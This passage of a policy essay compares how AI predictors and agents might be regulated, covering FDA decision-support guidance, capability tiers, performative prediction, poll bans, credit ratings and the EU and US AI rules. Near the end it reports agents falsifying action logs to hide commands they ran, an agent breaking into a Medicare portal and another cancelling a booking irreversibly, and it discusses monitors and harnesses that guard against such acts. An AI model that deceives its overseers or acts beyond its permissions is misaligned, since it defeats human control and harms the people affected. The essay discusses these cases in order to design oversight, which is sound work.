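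*Independent review.* A developer could list the inputs and explain the equation in plain language, but the alert calls for an immediate response, which leaves little time to review them. The FDA lists an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. It also counts software that detects deterioration from hourly readings and alerts staff as a device. The Stanford alert would therefore probably fail this test, and the leniency for single scores wouldn't apply.

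The answer could change if the hospital calculated the score once, from routine readings, and used it to plan the following week's care. The official said in March that a score doesn't become a device just because the patients are in hospital, or even in intensive care. If the staff had the time and information to review the score, the FDA probably wouldn't enforce the rules. A score that missed as many deteriorating patients as Stanford's did could then be used for planning without FDA review.

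### The case for fewer rules

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the new guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington gives a practical reason for the policy on single answers, which is that under the 2022 guidance developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one was suitable. A program that had identified the right drug might have had to add alternatives that a doctor ought to reject, which would make the advice worse and not improve safety.

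Cost and access are also reasons for the change. A review before sale takes time and money, which a large company can spare more easily than a small developer or a university hospital. If the review keeps a useful score off the market, patients lose the benefit, and nobody records the loss as a harm caused by software. Neither Covington nor Cooley quantifies these effects, so their size is hard to judge. The Stanford alert appears to have reduced emergencies, which suggests that the benefits can be substantial, but the FDA still intends to regulate alerts of that kind.

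A third argument is that doctors are competent to judge advice. Cooley notes that they make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That paper is weak support for a rule about hospitals, but there is better evidence for the concern than the FDA cites. For example, the radiology residents chose worse follow-up when the AI's estimate was wrong.

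Some critics of the 2022 guidance objected mainly on legal grounds. The regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson argued that Congress had never made urgency a test, and that adding one unduly restricted both developers and physicians (BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). Senator Bill Cassidy said in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Moving urgency to the independent-review criterion partly addresses this objection, because the law does require that a professional be able to review the advice, and someone who has to act within minutes may be unable to.

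### The case against the change

Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry most that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. The guidance recommends that developers describe their validation studies to users, but a busy doctor must then judge whether the studies were good enough, with less time and usually less statistical training than a specialist reviewer at the FDA.

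The limits of the new policy are also vague. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In one of the FDA's examples, software sorts patients with chronic back pain into either conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist. If that counts as a case with only one appropriate option, a developer could say the same of almost any program that recommends one option out of several.

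The FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment, so doctors, patients and statisticians had no formal chance to raise such problems. A year earlier, in January 2025, it had rejected a petition about the 2022 guidance and defended positions that it has since relaxed, according to the National Law Review. The revised guidance cites no new evidence that clinicians had become better at catching software errors.

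Chatbots make the independent-review criterion harder to apply. The official said in March that software built on a large language model may qualify if it gives professionals enough information to review its recommendations. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how medical chatbots for clinicians, or AI-written prescription renewals like those in Utah, could meet the criteria. A chatbot can supply reasons and references for nearly any answer, so their presence alone is weak evidence that a doctor could spot a wrong one.

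The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors actually review the advice. The guidance says that some developers may need to test this with users. When asked in March what evidence would be enough, the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations. The guidance doesn't call for developers to test clinicians on advice known to contain errors, as the radiology experiments did.

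## What should the level of oversight depend on?

Under existing rules, the level of oversight can depend on how much time a doctor has to check a system's advice, what a developer intends the software for, or how heavily a lender relies on a score. Each of these criteria can lead to the wrong level of oversight, as when a credit score is regulated more strictly than a program that threatens debtors. Legislators could instead base oversight on the form of a system's output, how much it does without a person, how far it changes outcomes, or whether those changes feed back into its training.

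### The form of the output

An inspector can easily check the form of a system's output before anyone uses the product by reading the description of its interface. This requires no access to the model or its training data. The test works fairly well for a score that appears on a nurse's screen and goes nowhere else.

But the debt collector's predictor also passes, even though ordinary code turns its forecasts into threats. The test can also be too strict, since a program that can only book meeting rooms fails it. An inspector could improve the test by tracing what happens to the output after it leaves the interface, but that amounts to checking how much the whole system does without a person.

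### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would base the level of oversight on autonomy, generality and intelligence. The institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts systems by how many of these three properties they have to a high degree. A system is strongly autonomous if it can complete tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight. It is strongly general if it can do many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

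| Tier | Systems in it | Duties before training | Duties before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two, such as OpenAI's o3 | Registration | An approved estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets requirements such as a permanent off switch |
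| 4 | Any system that uses more than 10²⁷ calculations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree otherwise | The same |

This scheme doesn't exempt predictors. If LawZero built a version of Scientist AI that matched experts in every field, it would be in tier 2 even though it couldn't act. Aguirre also proposes that developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm those systems cause, even if nobody was negligent. Developers of passive systems could apply to be held to the ordinary rule instead, under which a victim normally has to show fault.

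Testers can check autonomy by giving a system tools and a long task and seeing how far it gets without help, but it is hard to decide which system to test. The institute lists GPT-4 as a model without strong autonomy, but the computer-operating agent that Chen and colleagues supervised with SafePred ran on GPT-4o, a later version. Aguirre would also count a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it act by itself. Since a few lines of code can be enough, that definition could put almost every highly capable predictor in tier 3, so the scheme would hardly distinguish predictors from agents among the most capable systems.

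The tiers work badly for ordinary scoring software. A program that estimates which welfare claimants are committing fraud is neither autonomous nor general, so it would be in tier 1 and need an audit only if it matched expert investigators. A less accurate program would be in tier 0 and need nothing, even though it would flag more innocent people. Aguirre designed the tiers for large-scale dangers and expects other laws to cover everyday harms, so this flaw is a reason not to use the tiers alone.

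### Measured influence

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner propose judging predictive systems by how much they change what they predict, as well as by accuracy and computing cost. They suspect that every significant prediction about society has some such effect. Measuring influence would distinguish Stanford's hospital alert, which seems to have changed patients' care, from Wisconsin's dropout scores, which had little or no measurable effect. The two systems can't be distinguished by the form of their output or their level of autonomy.

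The best check is an experiment that provides the prediction in some randomly chosen cases and withholds it in others. If the outcome happens with average frequency p, and an inspector wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d² cases.

Large effects are much easier to measure than small ones, which helps a regulator that mainly wants to find large ones. On the imaginary ward, where an alert cuts deterioration from 40% to 20%, about 84 patients in each group would be enough to detect the effect. To detect a one-point change in turnout when about 60% of people vote, the inspector would need about 38,400 voters in each group. The inspector would also have to keep one group from seeing a forecast that is in every newspaper.

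*When Predictions Shape Reality* reviews some alternatives. One method can show whether a change in the data came from the model or from something else, but it requires the developer to misclassify some cases on purpose. That might be acceptable for film recommendations, but hardly for patients. Another tracks users' behaviour over time without an experiment, but changes that had other causes may be wrongly attributed to the platform.

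Influence is also different from harm. A hurricane forecast that persuades a million people to leave the coast has great influence, and that influence is beneficial. A system can also do great harm without much measurable influence. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million harmless questions and gives one answer that helps somebody make a weapon. An inspector who sampled 10,000 conversations at random would have about a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the harmful one.

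### Feedback into training

Consequence-invariant training means that developers never reward or select a model for what its outputs cause. It addresses the model's motives rather than its effects. An auditor could use the developer's records to check for this before release. For each forecast used in training, the auditor would ask whether anyone could have acted on it before the outcome was known. The records should also show where rewards came from and how the developer chose between versions. The choices between versions are the easiest part to miss because they don't change the training code.

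This check is most useful for very capable systems, where a learned habit of steering events could do the most damage and ordinary tests might miss it. Lu and Bengio say that today's leading models don't meet the standard, so the check wouldn't yet exempt many of them.

However, a model can pass this audit and still do harm. In the radiotherapy example, the model learned only from old records, but 20 more patients died when the hospital used it to ration treatment. A careless auditor could also fail a harmless system. A weather model that trains every night on the day's weather learns from events that followed its forecasts, but the forecasts didn't affect the weather. To interpret the training records, the auditor has to know whether the predictions influence the outcomes.

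### Bans on election polls

Some governments restrict predictions that might change events. According to Research Live (2023), 46% of the 157 countries in a survey by two polling associations limited the publication of polls before elections, and 15% allowed no election polling at all.

Canada used to ban new poll results in the last three days of a campaign, because a misleading poll might influence voters when it was too late to correct it. Newspaper companies challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down by five votes to three in 1998. According to the summary of the ruling, *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)*, the majority accepted the ban's aim but found no widespread or significant harm. They did not regard Canadian voters as a vulnerable group, and the government hadn't explained why it didn't try something less intrusive. The three dissenting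 judges considered the ban a reasonable limit on free speech.

Canada now relies mainly on disclosure. Under the *Canada Elections Act* (2000), whoever first publishes a poll during a campaign must say who paid for it, who carried it out and when, how many people the pollster contacted, and any margin of error. The sponsor must also publish a report online on the poll's methods, including any weighting of the answers. Canada still bans new results on polling day until a district's polling stations close. According to ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, France also shortened its ban after a free-speech challenge, to 24 hours before the vote. The office compares disclosure to a "health warning".

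Spain kept a five-day ban on publishing polls before elections, but newspapers have found a way around it. Before the general election of July 2023, the Barcelona daily El Periódico sent readers to polls on hidden pages of the website of The Adelaide Review, an Australian paper that had closed in 2020 and belonged to the same owner (InDaily's *Defunct Adelaide newspaper used to skirt Spanish electoral laws* (2023)). ElNacional.cat lists similar polls in an Andorran newspaper going back to 2008. Betting prices can also reveal secret information. In January 2026, more than €4 million reportedly went into bets on Portugal's presidential election in the hours before the results, which raised suspicions that someone had leaked exit polls. The gambling regulator ordered the betting site Polymarket blocked, but its stated reasons were that the site had no licence and that Portugal bans political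 betting (The Block's *Portugal orders Polymarket blocked after election bets surge before results announced* (2026)).

These bans are hard to justify from the evidence on voting, because most measured effects of polls are small and some are welcome. For example, *Identifying the effect of election closeness on voter turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues) found that close polls raised turnout in Swiss referendums. The case for secrecy is much stronger for exit polls. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that they lowered turnout in French overseas territories by about 11 percentage points. France dealt with that by changing when those territories vote, without restricting anyone's speech.

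AI makes an election blackout even harder to maintain. Canada's rules apply to surveys, so they probably don't cover a model that forecasts an election from economic data without surveying voters. Voters can also ask a chatbot for the odds, even if newspapers can't publish them.

### Credit ratings after 2008

A credit rating is a prediction of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, the rating agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. When investors sued, the agencies argued that a rating was only an opinion, which American law protects as free speech. In 2009 a federal court in New York refused to apply the usual protection to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors.

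Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* describes the Act as promising less reliance on credit ratings, more disclosure, more liability to investors and closer public oversight. Congress also wrote into the U.S. Code a finding that the rating agencies' work is "fundamentally commercial in character" and that they should meet the same standards of liability as auditors and securities analysts.

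The part about reliance is the most relevant to AI. Many rules had allowed banks and funds to hold an investment only if its rating was high enough, so a downgrade could force them to sell. Such a rule turns an opinion into an action, as the debt collector's code does. The Act required federal agencies to remove these references to ratings from their rules. Rating agencies could still publish whatever ratings they liked, but fewer consequences followed automatically.

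Liability was harder to impose. Once the agencies could be sued over ratings quoted in the official documents for new securities, they refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Some issuers couldn't sell their securities without quoting a rating, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, excused issuers of asset-backed securities from the requirement, as the law firm Chapman and Cutler notes. The SEC can also inspect the agencies every year, but it doesn't publicly identify the agencies it inspects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). A bad inspection therefore does little damage to an agency's reputation.

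Researchers disagree about whether ratings improved. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found no evidence that the law made corporate bond ratings more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015), citing the same research, reports that false warnings nearly doubled and that bond prices fell only about half as much after a downgrade as they had before the law. But Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found that ratings became more informative after the law, except for highly complex assets. That exception is discouraging because complex mortgage investments were at the centre of the crisis. Both studies compare periods before and after a financial upheaval, so the law may not explain all of the change.

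One explanation for the false warnings is that an agency that can be sued for missing a default, but not for overstating risk, has a reason to exaggerate. If it counts each missed default double, as in the weighted hospital score, it does best by forecasting about 18% for a bond with a 10% risk. Lawmakers who make AI developers liable only for dangers their models fail to predict should expect similar exaggeration.

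In both precedents, the free-speech objection was strongest against rules about what someone may publish. It is much weaker against rules about what a bank, a hospital or a government office may do with a prediction. Those rules are also harder to evade through a website in another jurisdiction.

### Duties that fit the risk

Most of the danger from an agent comes from actions nobody approved, so its owner has to limit what it can reach. Lu and Bengio assign this job to the "harness", the software that controls an agent's tools, permissions and network connections. Before a consequential action, the harness checks whether the action is authorised and has the right target, and what it would probably cause. It can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

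Action logs help only if the agent can't falsify them. In security tests in 2026, some OpenAI agents worked out how to make a record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio propose a separate monitor that receives copies of everything an agent does through a one-way channel, which the agent can't write to. Owners also need a way to stop the agent, but stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done. The gym-booking agent couldn't restore the cancelled reservation, so owners should have a person approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

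None of this helps much with overseeing a hospital score, because the score takes no actions to log. Any predictor that seems likely to have a large influence needs a trial that compares outcomes with and without its predictions, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

After the trial, a hospital could keep a small "held-out" group whose care never depends on the prediction. Their records show what happens without it, so a developer who retrains the model on them won't mistake successful warnings for false alarms. But withholding alerts from 84 patients in the imaginary ward would cause about 17 more of them to deteriorate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* treats this as a serious ethical concern. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by introducing the software on a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing them with the wards still waiting. Once a trial has shown a large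 benefit, a permanent held-out group would be hard to defend in intensive care, but much easier to defend for school warnings or video recommendations.

When any of several forecasts would come true if published, the publisher should also record who chose between them and why. For the bank, the record would show which forecasts were available (10%, 60% and 90%), which one the newspaper printed, what rule selected it and who approved the rule.

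Dependence on a single source needs a separate limit, and counting suppliers isn't enough. If n forecasters each have a typical error of σ, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ten forecasters use similar language models and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces the error by only about a quarter, compared with about two-thirds if their errors were independent. A bank supervisor could check for this correlation by comparing the forecasters' past mistakes. It could then require banks to consult sources that make different mistakes, without restricting what newspapers print.

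Few rules yet require any of this. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that predictions that shape the world place new responsibilities on developers, on the organisations that use the predictions, and on regulators and policymakers. It notes that research on the ethics of algorithms has concentrated on bias, fairness and discrimination, and calls on the field to investigate and manage performative prediction as well. The paper is short and doesn't offer a set of rules, but the gap it identifies is real, because a credit model could treat every group equally and still push borrowers into default by raising their interest rates.

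Developers of highly capable predictors and agents should test whether the system would help someone attack a server or make a weapon, and protect it against theft. Tests on a predictor have to include ordinary code that sends it thousands of queries and sorts the answers, since a filter for dangerous text won't flag a list of probabilities. Theft is a particular problem for designs like Scientist AI, because the guardrail is separate from the predictor and a thief could run the predictor without it.

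### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which it defines by the wide range of tasks they can do. It presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are the same whether the model only answers questions or runs an agent.

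The EU AI Act gives some weight to the distinction between predicting and acting. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Autonomy and tools matter mainly for agents, while the number of users is a rough measure of influence and could lead the Commission to designate a widely read predictor. A narrow forecasting model wouldn't qualify however many people relied on it, because only general-purpose models can be designated.

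In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major AI proposals before it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. As described, none of these powers depends on whether a model predicts or acts. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would suit a case like the break-in at the Medicare portal, but it is less clear that publishing a forecast would count as an action, even if the forecast started a bank run.

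Rules based on capability make sense for misuse and theft, where predictors and agents pose similar risks. But they don't require the permissions an agent needs or the trials an influential predictor needs, so other laws have to require those.

### Three systems under the four tests

The table shows how the tests apply to a weather model, a score that a national benefits agency uses to find fraud, and a highly capable system that answers questions on any subject but can't act.

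| | Weather model | Fraud score | Question-answering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of output | Forecast | Score | Text and probabilities |
| Future of Life Institute tier | Probably 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Influence | None on the weather, large on what people do | Large if officials stop payments because of it | Usually small for one answer, occasionally extreme |
| Effects rewarded in training | No | Yes, if the agency keeps whichever version seems to catch the most fraud | Yes, if users' approval earns rewards |

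The weather model needs the least oversight. Anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather, so its errors are easy to see. The main danger is that airlines, farmers and emergency services come to depend on it and it fails in a rare storm, so a national weather service should keep a second model that works differently. The institute's tier 1 calls for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but this would add little.

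The fraud score's output and tier make it look just as modest, but it could do a great deal of harm. Suppose the agency pays a million people, the software flags 20,000 of them, and investigators find wrongful payments in 4,000 of those cases, or 20%. To judge whether the score is useful, the agency should also check a random 2,000 of the people who weren't flagged, because investigators will find few mistakes among people they never examine. If they find wrongful payments in 300 of those cases, or 15%, the score is only slightly better than picking names at random. If they find 20, or 1%, the score is valuable. Without that check, the agency can't tell whether the score is valuable, and if it retrains the software on the cases it found, the next version will learn where investigators looked.

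The agency should also test how the score affects officials' decisions. It could hide the score from a randomly chosen group of officials and compare how often officials with and without it wrongly stop payments. Claimants need a way to challenge a decision before the money stops, because a correction six months later does little to help a family that can't pay its rent now.

The question-answering system should first have misuse testing, control over who may ask what, and security against theft, all before release. Its training records matter more than those of the other two systems because it is the only one capable enough to find subtle ways of steering people if training rewarded that. Trials of its influence make sense for particular uses, such as diagnosis in a hospital, because no single experiment could cover every question people ask. If a customer connects it to an email account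 and lets it send messages, the combined system needs the same permissions, logs and off switch as an agent, and usually only the customer can provide them.
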